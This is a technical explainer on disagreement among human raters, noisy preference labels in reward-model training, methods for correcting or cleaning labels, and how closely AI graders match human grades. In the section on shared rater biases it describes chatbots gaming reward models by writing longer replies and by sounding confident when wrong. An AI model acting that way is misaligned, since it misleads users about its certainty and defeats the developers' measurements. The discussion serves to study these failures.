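This can make an AI grader look worse than it is. A grader might detect both readings of the comment and answer "toxic" whenever both are plausible. It would be marked wrong against the majority label of "not toxic", even though 60% of the raters would accept its answer. A second grader that detects the same two readings but answers "not toxic" in such cases would be marked right. The first grader is the better choice for a forum that aims to remove anything most people could reasonably call toxic, but the usual validation would score the second one higher.

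In the final version of their study, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as graders on 11 rating tasks. The grader chosen by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets, though the gap was not typically that large. An August 2025 version, which tested eight models, reports a 30% gap and uses toxicity as its main example. In that example, forced choice ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. Response sets ranked Mistral Small first, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small was.

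That example rests on an assumption, because the dataset behind it, Civil Comments, contains only forced choices. Its labels allow the researchers to recover three answers: "very toxic", "toxic", and "not toxic or hard to say". They had to suppose how many people in the last group would also have accepted "toxic". In an analysis of the same dataset with five graders, they varied this share and measured how often each grader's decisions matched the human ones, counting a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would accept that label:

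| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 matches | Mistral Small matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

Forced-choice agreement selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row, which is a good choice only if few raters were torn. Raising the assumed share of torn raters can only change comments from "not toxic" to "toxic" in the human standard. So if Mistral Small's labels stayed the same, it must have labeled at least 94% of the comments toxic, which is useful only to someone with an extremely broad definition of toxicity. The example is convincing evidence that we can't tell from forced choices which grader is better, but weak evidence that Mistral Small is better.

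In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues also found that rater error often did less harm than forced choice. The choice of grader suffered less when raters reported the wrong response set 30% of the time than when people and graders resolved doubtful cases in opposite directions. Errors in human ratings, like random errors in test labels, tend not to change the ranking of graders, but graders resolve doubt in different ways, which can change it. Rater error still strongly distorted estimates of how common toxic content was, and in some conditions it changed the ranking too.

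### Which disagreements are worth keeping?

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, propose using the type of task to decide how to treat disagreement. Some tasks have an answer that anyone can observe, such as how often the name Susan appears in a document. Disagreement on these tasks is noise, and a team should remove it. In other tasks, such as classifying an image, clear guidelines help but some images remain ambiguous. The most subjective tasks, such as identifying sexist or political language, draw on people's own beliefs and experience. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement on these tasks is information and that the team should record it.

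A single chatbot reply usually raises questions of all these types. Raters can count words to check whether it stayed under 200, but whether it answered the question may be partly ambiguous, and whether its tone was condescending depends on the reader. So it makes more sense to sort the individual questions on the rating form by type than to sort whole tasks.

Agreement doesn't show which type a question belongs to, because people can agree firmly on how to label a subjective statement. Kraus and Kroll imagine raters separating factual statements from evaluative religious speech. They expect high agreement that "Easter is a Christian holiday" is factual and that a claim about which religions are the most peaceful is evaluative. They expect raters to disagree about a remark on the misery in some men's eyes that ends with "Bless them!" Yet they rank the claim about peaceful religions as the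 most subjective of the three.

Pursuing agreement for its own sake can also ruin a measurement. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a result few viewers would accept.

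Keeping disagreement means storing all the ratings instead of one label. Ghafouri and colleagues, citing *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), say developers usually train reward models to predict the majority label and remove or downweight disputed items. Either practice loses the difference between a narrow majority and a large one, which soft labels preserve. Disputed items are often the ones where a developer most needs to know what people think.

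But not every recorded disagreement is informative. Kraus and Kroll argue that responses to a subjective question are not all equally valid, because some raters will always be tired, distracted or confused. A small panel also provides little information about the distribution of views. If two of three raters prefer reply A, the 95% interval for the share of all such raters who prefer it runs from about 9% to 99%. A different panel could also give a different distribution. Kraus and Kroll expect answers to their religious examples to vary with where raters live and who they are.

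Individual ratings are worth keeping even though a deployed system has to make a single decision, such as whether to remove a forum comment or which chatbot reply to send. That decision can be made later from the stored ratings. Suppose that on one forum, leaving a comment up causes three units of annoyance to each reader who finds it toxic, and removing it causes one unit to each reader who doesn't. If p is the share who find it toxic, removal is better when 3p > 1 − p, or p is above 25%. A forum that weighs the two harms equally would use a threshold of 50%. Both forums can use the same stored ratings, but if the dataset contains only the majority label, the threshold is already fixed at 50%.

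Guerdan and colleagues make a similar argument for response sets. They want the people who use an AI grader to decide how to treat doubtful cases. A moderator, for example, may want to filter out anything that is toxic on at least one reasonable reading. Under forced choice, each rater makes that decision separately and leaves no record of it.

What a developer should do about a disagreement also depends on its cause. If raters are evenly split because nobody cares, the developer can choose the reply that is cheaper to produce without disappointing anyone. If half firmly prefer one reply and half the other, either choice disappoints half of the users, and it may be worth asking the user or offering a setting. If raters understood the question differently, the developer should rewrite it before drawing any conclusion about what people want.

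### Asking questions that reveal the cause

The most direct way to find out how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves is to have each rater grade some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters each grade 2,000 items at $0.50 per grade, so repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

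For a choice between two replies, the repeats give a rough estimate of how often raters have no preference. If they toss a mental coin on those items and always repeat themselves on the others, then:

share of items with no preference = 2 × (1 − share of choices repeated)

If raters repeat every real preference and choose at random otherwise, those who repeat 80% of their choices have no preference on 40% of the items. The true share could be lower, because slips of attention also reduce repetition. It could be higher if undecided raters always pick the first reply, which swapping the order of the replies the second time would reveal.

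Ghafouri and colleagues say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency reliably, which seems optimistic. With 20 repeats, an observed consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the rater could have no preference on about 5% to 75% of items. This is precise enough to identify someone answering at random but not to rank ordinary raters. The 500 repeats in their budget example would narrow the range for the whole group to about 33% to 47%.

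A tie option lets raters report indifference, but it works best if "tie" has only one meaning. A rater might choose it because the replies are equally good, because the better one depends on what the user wanted, or because she can't judge the subject. The developer needs to respond differently to each, so a form could offer them as separate answers. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, with no penalty for using it, and suggest treating frequent use as a sign that the item or the instructions are unclear. Raters who fear losing work for choosing this option will guess instead. Others may choose it to avoid effort, which repeated and obvious items can help to detect.

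Letting raters grade how strongly they prefer one reply over another helps those who are nearly indifferent only if the developer keeps the grades in training. Even then, a weak preference can come from someone who sees a small difference clearly or from someone torn between two large considerations, such as when one reply is more accurate but much ruder. Asking about accuracy and tone separately would distinguish the two cases.

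The format can also change the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people preferred one option in a direct choice but gave the other a higher number when they rated each alone. A team that switches from ratings to comparisons may no longer be measuring the same preferences.

The advice on instructions for raters conflicts somewhat. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete rubrics with examples, and separate ratings for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. Kraus and Kroll warn against defining vague concepts exhaustively, and prefer to rely on raters' ordinary understanding. Most rating forms can follow both, because a detailed definition suits "complete" better than "offensive". Kraus and Kroll also recommend practice rounds, short tasks and a small pilot study. If raters in the pilot disagree because they misunderstood the instructions, clearer instructions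 should help. If they still disagree with clearer instructions, the question probably depends on personal judgement.

Letting raters give several answers avoids the forced choice. For a yes-or-no question, Guerdan and colleagues suggest adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In their simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a grader as three forced-choice ratings per item.

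One extra option isn't enough for longer scales, because a five-step scale has 31 possible combinations of acceptable grades. If the acceptable grades are always next to each other, only 15 combinations remain, and a form can capture them by asking for the lowest and highest reasonable grades. A rater who hesitates between 3 and 4 can then record both, so nobody has to guess later whether her 3 was firm.

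When raters can accept more than one answer, counting a grader as correct whenever its answer falls within the acceptable set is too generous if raters accept almost anything. Guerdan and colleagues instead compare the share of raters who accept each possible answer with the probability that the grader accepts it, and average the squared differences. In the toxicity example, 60% of raters accept "toxic" and 70% accept "not toxic". A grader that accepts both labels does best, with an error of (0.4² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.125, compared with 0.225 for one that accepts only "not toxic" and 0.325 for one that accepts only "toxic". A form that allowed only one answer would not let the grader accept both.

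## What do noisy preferences do to a reward model, and can training correct for it?

Most developers keep only the winner of each comparison, so a slip, a coin toss and a firm preference all look the same in the training data. The usual formula for fitting a reward model, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, does allow for inconsistent choices. It gives each reply a score, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

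P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With no gap, raters choose A half of the time. With a gap of 1 they choose it 73% of the time, with a gap of 2 88%, and with a gap of 4 98%. The reward model is a neural network that computes r from the text of a prompt and a reply. Training adjusts it to reduce this loss, averaged over all recorded comparisons:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

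A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the chosen reply scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If raters chose A in 88% of many comparisons with B, the loss is smallest when A scores 2 points higher than B. A single score per reply can't represent every pattern of choices. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that complex preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

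### Random flips compress the rewards

Suppose random slips reverse a share e of the recorded choices, and p is the true rate at which raters prefer A. The data then show A as the winner when a rater preferred A and didn't slip, or preferred B and did:

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

With a true gap of 2 and 15% of choices flipped, the observed rate is 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.881 = 0.767. The reward model fits the gap that matches this rate, log(0.767 / 0.233) = 1.19. Other gaps shrink by different amounts:

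| True gap | True preference for A | Observed preference | Fitted gap | Part of the gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 59% | 0.35 | 69% |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.67 | 67% |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 1.19 | 59% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% | 1.64 | 41% |
| No limit | 100% | 85% | 1.73 | – |

However much better reply A is, it wins at most 85% of comparisons in the data, so the fitted score gap cannot exceed 1.73. The largest differences in quality therefore shrink the most, and a harmful reply can end up with a score similar to that of a merely clumsy one.

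For any single pair, flips leave the better reply ahead as long as the flip rate e is below 50%. But flips can reverse the order of two replies when the reward model has to infer that order from other comparisons. Suppose A is 4 points better than Z, while B is 1.5 points better than M, which is 1.5 points better than Z, so B is 3 points better than Z. If raters compare only those three pairs, flips shrink the gap of 4 to 1.64 and each gap of 1.5 to 0.96. B then scores 1.91 above Z and overtakes A. Comparing A with B directly would help prevent this.

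In reinforcement learning, the developer usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the best solution, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Take two replies that are equally likely at the start, with β = 1. If their rewards differ by 2, the chatbot gives the better one 88% of the time, but if that gap shrinks to 1.19, it does so only 77% of the time. Lowering β to about 0.59 would restore the gap of 2 to full strength, but the gap of 4 would still act like 2.76, and the gap of 1 would act like 1.13.

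Noise does less damage when raters make mistakes mainly on close pairs. Their choices may then follow σ(gap / 2). If they do, every fitted gap is half the true one, with no ceiling, and halving β fully corrects the error. A developer can check for random slips by including some pairs with an obvious winner and seeing whether raters still pick the loser, say, 15% of the time.

### The chatbot can exploit a shared taste

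Random flips don't favour any particular kind of reply. But if all raters choose as if every extra 100 words added 0.5 to a reply's quality, the reward model learns this bonus along with their other preferences.

If the two replies in the raters' comparisons usually differ by about 50 words, the bonus typically adds about 0.25 to the longer one's score, which changes their order only when they are almost equally good. But the chatbot can add many more words than that. Writing 400 more words gains it 2 points, as much as an improvement in quality that 88% of unbiased choices would favour. If it starts out equally likely to give a short reply and an equally good one 400 words longer, training with β = 1 raises the share of long replies to 88%, and training with β = 0.5 raises it to 98%.

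A preference for confident wording works the same way. A chatbot can leave out "I'm not sure" without knowing anything more, so it can earn the extra reward for confidence even on questions it gets wrong. Lambert warns that strong optimisation against a reward model amplifies such biases.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares reward models of different sizes. With a reward model of 7 billion parameters, the chatbot tended to raise its reward by writing longer replies. With one of 72 billion, reply lengths were much more stable, and the chatbot was about 3% more accurate on a mathematics test. This is good evidence that chatbots exploit length, but not that raters caused it, since a small reward model may use length as a proxy for qualities it can't detect.

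A developer could estimate the length bonus and subtract it when scoring. This assumes that raters are always wrong to prefer the longer reply, but some replies are longer because they include a step the user needs. Experts would have to judge a sample of pairs to find out how much of the bonus is a mistake.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

Developers who record how strongly a rater prefers a reply can use the grade in training. One method adds a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

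L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If raters choose A 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1 without a margin and about 1.65 with a margin of 1 on every choice. Another method replaces the win with a soft label t, a probability that the chosen reply is the better one:

L = −t log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (1 − t) log σ(r_rejected − r_chosen)

This loss is smallest when the gap is log[t / (1 − t)], so setting t to 0.6 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better" gives target gaps of 0.41 and 2.94. An ordinary win corresponds to t = 1. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, so training can keep widening the gap even after the reward model has memorised the pair.

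A margin uses the grade as a measure of the distance between the replies, while a soft label uses it as the chance that the preference is right. These can differ, since a rater may be certain that one reply has fewer spelling mistakes and still think that it hardly matters. Both methods also rely on raters using the words in the same way. If one rater saves "much better" for dangerous errors and another uses it for every clear win, the second rater's tastes will produce more of the large gaps.

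A team can at least check its soft labels against pairs that have several ratings. For pairs where the first rater called one reply "slightly better", it can count how often a second rater picks the same reply and use that share as the soft label t.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, estimated the strength of preferences without asking raters. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences. For each pair of replies, they measured how much higher each model scored the rater's choice than the other reply, then averaged the ten results. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average favored the reply the rater had rejected. The researchers checked these averages by having GPT-4 pick the better reply in a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on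 96% of the pairs where the models most strongly favored the rater's choice, but on only 16% of those where they most strongly contradicted it.

This striking difference comes from real labels, with no added flips. But GPT-4 and the reward models could share a bias toward longer responses that the careful raters in the minority lack. One of the proposed methods converts the averages into soft labels, which in effect trains a new reward model to reproduce the average of the first ten. This can reduce the effect of individual models' errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that all ten share.

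### How many points does noise cost?

The most quoted figure comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's preferences as the truth, had it choose the better of two summaries or chatbot replies, and corrupted between 5% and 50% of its choices. They trained a small language model (770 million parameters) on these choices and measured the share of prompts on which the large reward model preferred its output to that of the same model before preference training.

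They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), as do several of the experiments below. DPO trains the chatbot directly with the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models. It treats β log(π/π₀) as a reply's reward, where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained chatbot and the starting model give to that reply. Because DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, its results are only indirect evidence about how one would behave.

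Below 30% noise, adding 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the choices wrong, the win rate stayed above 50%. This pattern follows because noise multiplies the signal by (1 − 2e), where e is the share of wrong choices. The first 10 points of noise remove a fifth of the signal, while going from 40% to 50% removes all that remains. For closely matched replies, the number of comparisons needed for the same precision grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is about 1.6 at 10% noise, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

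Xu, Ye and colleagues, among others, repeat the figure of 30 points for 10 without saying that it applies only to very noisy data. Gao and colleagues cite estimated noise rates of 19% to 37% for human choices on one chatbot test, which are below the steepest part of the curve. Those estimates count any departure from a reference choice as noise, including reasonable disagreement.

How much noise harms performance also depends on the task. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that human raters mislabelled 5% to 10% of comparisons of video-game play. When simulated raters made mistakes at that rate, performance fell little in most games but significantly in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

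### Building the errors into the loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, the forward correction described earlier for graded labels carries over directly. With p = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the loss becomes:

L = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

A true gap of 2 now predicts an observed rate of 77%, which matches the data, so training no longer shrinks the gap. The correction changes how strongly each pair pushes the two rewards apart. If the reward model gives the recorded winner only a 5% chance of being the better reply, the ordinary loss pushes with a strength of 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. With e = 0.15, the strength falls to 0.18. Training then largely ignores a label that looks like a mistake, but it also largely ignores a careful rater who noticed an error that the reward model misses.

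Xu, Ye and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair, estimating it from the replies' lengths, how predictable their wording is, and the gap between their rewards. They prove that with the right flip rates, training with this loss gives the same solution as training on clean data. But the estimate uses only the averages and absolute differences of these quantities, which stay the same when the two replies are swapped, so it can't take into account whether the longer reply is the better one. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ a lot, but not that they favor the longer reply.

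Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the errors during training, with a procedure close to Dawid and Skene's. Let η be a rater's estimated reliability, and p the probability that the current chatbot gives to the rater's choice. The probability that the label is right is:

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

If a rater has a reliability of 0.9 and the chatbot gives their choice a 20% probability, w is 0.69. The method then trains on w as a soft label, sets each rater's reliability to the average w of their labels, and repeats.

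Cao and colleagues added no flips in their main test. The data didn't identify the raters, so they treated all the labels as one person's. They scored the results on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI grader compares a chatbot's replies with reference replies and adjusts for length. Their method raised the win rate of a chatbot based on Mistral-7B from 28.5% to 35.5%, and of one based on Llama-3-8B from 40.8% to 44.1%. The correction for random flips in *Provably Robust DPO*, by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, reached 37.3% on Llama-3, less than ordinary DPO.

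A second test used MultiPref, a dataset with real disagreement among 227 identified raters. Win rates rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3. This is better evidence than any test with artificial flips, because real raters don't err at random. Cao and colleagues used artificial flips only to check the reliability estimates, which followed the true values closely.

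The 7-point gain on Mistral probably overstates the method's benefit. It came with a starting reliability of 0.9, while values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave gains of only 2 to 3 points on the same benchmark. The method also assumes that each pair has one correct answer. On MultiPref, it may give less weight not only to careless raters but also to those who want something different from a chatbot. The AI grader might score the resulting model higher, but users who share those raters' views would not.

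*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) also estimates raters' reliability and infers the correct label from several ratings. It then gives more weight in training to pairs on which raters agree. The abstract reports better results than widely used methods but doesn't specify whether the disagreement was real or artificial.

### Does it help to drop doubtful pairs?

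Agreement may be a poor guide to which pairs are useful. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, asked 50 people to judge each pair of video clips of a simulated figure that was learning to stand, walk or run. After the first round of judgments, they trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. The table gives the resulting performance relative to training on the task's true reward, which scores 1:

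| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results every time, but choosing those with the highest agreement beat random selection only on running, and by less than a standard deviation. One possible reason is that obvious pairs show which reply is better but give the reward model little information about how far apart the replies are. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the size of the gap is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one reply is preferred. This is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.02 for a pair with a 98% favourite.

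The disagreement here was real, though the setting is very different from chatbots. Each label was also the majority view of 50 people, which left few individual mistakes for filtering to remove. Filtering by agreement might help more with two or three raters per pair, but it can't be done with only one.

Gao and colleagues tried another filter, which kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality. It didn't help when labels were flipped purely at random, because an obvious pair was as likely to be flipped as a close one. It helped consistently when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though it discarded over half of the data. But they measured the difference in quality with the same large reward model that defined the true preferences, and no developer has such a model.

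For a test on datasets as developers find them, Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four public preference datasets, some with human labels and some with labels from AI models. The most successful method used six public reward models and flagged a pair when more than half of them contradicted its label. Yeh and Li then either removed the flagged pairs or reversed their labels, trained a chatbot with DPO, and had a separate reward model score its replies:

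| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the flagged labels did worse than removing them on all four datasets, and very badly on PKU-SafeRLHF. If most of the labels had been mistakes, reversing them should have worked at least as well, since it keeps more data. Many of the flagged pairs probably had no clear winner, or had one that the six reward models failed to identify. Removing them is safer because it doesn't require knowing which response is better.

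On HelpSteer2, 8 of the 13 methods scored lower than no cleaning. About half of the ratings collected for that dataset had already been discarded, which may have left few errors to find. The gains on the other datasets may also be overstated, because the six reward models and the one that did the scoring could share biases. Cleaning would then make the data agree more with the scoring model without making the labels more accurate.

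### Why test accuracy says little about the trained chatbot

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it scores the chosen reply higher in held-out pairs. Random errors in the test labels shrink the measured differences between reward models. If the raters who labeled the test set share the training raters' preference for long replies, a reward model that learns this preference gets higher accuracy. Accuracy also depends only on which reply scores higher, so it doesn't change when flipped training labels compress the gaps between scores.

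A perfectly labelled test would still miss something, because it counts all mistakes equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which replies become more likely during reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, a reply's score inside the chatbot (its logit) changes at this rate:

probability of the reply × (its reward − the average reward)

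Suppose a chatbot gives a poor reply 49% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 1%, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.26. In training, the mediocre reply's logit rises at 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the excellent one's at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074, about 16 times more slowly. Training can get stuck on the mediocre reply for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre reply a 0 would avoid this, because only the excellent reply would have an above-average reward. That mistake would lower the reward model's score on an accuracy test, even though it helps training. Shang and colleagues also prove that mistakes about replies the chatbot almost never gives have little effect.

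The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt. Shang and colleagues also tested versions of the accuracy measure that count harmful mistakes more heavily on real language models. These versions usually predicted the trained chatbot's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

The 2026 paper *R-Align* trained the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot separately with two reward models that had similar scores on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions in only one of them. In the other, its average score collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* likewise reports that reward models with higher scores on RewardBench, the test described earlier, didn't always produce better chatbots, and that resistance to exploitation mattered more.

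Accuracy is a better guide when nobody trains against the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several replies and the user gets the one with the highest reward. The replies stay close to what the chatbot already writes, so there is less chance of exploiting a flaw in the reward model. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy scores predicted best-of-N performance well, but concluded that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning. It advises developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's recipe within their own training set-up rather than simply download the model.

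Better-designed tests may narrow the gap. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with chatbot quality than other benchmarks' scores do, in both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. Until others confirm this, the most dependable check is a short training run with each candidate reward model, scored by raters or tests not used to build that model.

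## How well do AI graders reproduce human grades?

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI graders from nine companies on three public sets of paired replies, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons by human experts, who could also declare a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, many from mathematics and coding, labeled by which reply is correct rather than which one people prefer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected reply.

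| Benchmark | Percent agreement with the labels | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85%, leaving out human ties | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 |

### Why 85% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.48

On MT-Bench, a grader with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains little of the gap between the two figures. With three equally common labels, two raters match by chance a third of the time, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they say is higher when the labels are balanced, but balanced labels make it lower.

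The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The 85% leaves out pairs that people called a tie, but a chance rate of one third makes sense only if kappa includes "tie" as a third label. At that chance rate, a kappa of 0.48 means the grader matched about 65% of all the labels. If people called a fifth of the pairs a tie and the grader always picked a winner, the grader would match 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of the labels. Chance agreement would be 40%, so kappa would be 0.47.

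Results on RewardBench support the reading that Norman and colleagues include ties when they calculate kappa, though they don't say so outright. RewardBench's labels include no ties, and the kappas are close to the values expected after correcting agreement for chance with two equally common labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 95.6% agreement should give a kappa of 0.91, and the reported kappa is 0.90.

So the kappas on MT-Bench are low mostly because AI graders and people rarely mark the same pairs as ties. This matters if a developer wants to know when two replies are equally good. When one reply is better and the developer only needs to know which, agreement is 85%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70.

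### Rankings change with the benchmark

A grader that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. These are the kappas of six of the 21 graders, with their ranks in brackets:

| Grader | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
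| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7th) | 0.606 (9th) | 0.879 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8th) | 0.309 (18th) | 0.745 (18th) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Llama's fall of 15 places is the largest (the abstract gives a maximum of 14), and 11 of the 21 graders moved by at least four places. The MT-Bench ranks mean little, though, because each kappa there has a margin of error of about ±0.03 and only 0.035 separates 5th place from 17th. Llama's low score on JudgeBench is better evidence, because it is far below most of the other graders' scores.

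GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, released almost two years apart, score nearly the same on MT-Bench, but the newer model's kappa on JudgeBench is twice as high. Noisy human labels could be hiding the improvement on MT-Bench, since random label errors shrink the gaps between graders. Or both models may match people's tastes equally well, and the newer one may be better only at spotting mistakes. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is right. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so graders that normally reason at length may do better on JudgeBench than these figures suggest.

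### Vague scales

Developers often want a grade for a single reply, and the rubric may be vague. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for the complexity of short stories. A story gets a 3 if it "has some complexity but lacks depth in certain areas" and a 4 if it is "mostly complex with minor areas lacking depth". Neither a person nor a model can tell from these descriptions where the boundary between a 3 and a 4 lies.

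Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared precise and vague tasks directly. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The table compares the students' average score with the models' average score on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Benchmark | What the raters judged | Agreement (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
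|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.91 | 10% |
| MoralChoice | Moral choices | 0.89 | 10% |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity | 0.86 | 13% |
| SummEval | Quality of a summary | 0.58 | 10% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.57 | 16% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of an open-ended answer | 0.52 | 9% |

MT-Bench has the lowest ICC and the smallest average gap. Its 25 answers were probably of similar quality, which lowers an ICC. But the students still told the answers apart more consistently than the models did. The average of the twelve students' grades had a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.63 for the average of the six models' grades. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of six students would have reached about 0.82, so the models' disagreement with one another explains part of the low ICC.

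These ICCs come from averages. Over all six benchmarks, a single model's agreement with the students' average ranged from 0.60 for a small Mistral model to 0.82 for GPT-4o.

Noise in the human grades does not always explain why an AI grader disagrees with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 replies from 0 to 100, and any two of them correlated at 0.967 on average. The average of all nine had a reliability of 0.996, so by the square-root rule their errors could hardly lower a grader's correlation. Yet two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with that average at only 0.28 and 0.34. They scored the replies 23 and 10 points too high on average. LLaMA gave the same score in all three runs for 97% of replies and Qwen for 92%, so repeating the grading would not have revealed the problem.

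People rarely agree this closely about quality. The replies came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, and many were probably so bad that they were easy to grade. That makes the AI graders' failure more striking, but both graders were small, old models, and larger ones may do much better.

A clearer rubric can help AI graders match human grades. Zhang and colleagues had a model write several explanations for each human grade and kept only those that led to the same grade. They then used another model to turn these explanations into more detailed instructions. They report that the instructions raised agreement between AI graders and people, and among different AI graders. However, an explanation that leads to the human's grade may not be the human's reason for it, and graders using the rewritten rubric still have to separate stories with "some complexity" from "mostly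 complex" ones.

### Rubrics made of factual checks

AI and human graders can agree almost completely when the rubric covers only facts. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, such as turning maps and spreadsheets into a report on rooftop solar panels. An expert wrote a rubric for each task, with 71 pass-or-fail criteria on average. Criteria state the expected value, tolerance or format, so the grader doesn't have to solve the task. The AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, can open the submitted files, look at rendered pages and run code to check spreadsheet formulas.

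Three experts independently graded one submission for each of 50 tasks, without knowing which model had produced it. Pairs of experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria, and the AI grader agreed with the experts on 96.2%. The grader and the experts would agree on about 58% by chance, so the grader's kappa on the same items is 0.91.

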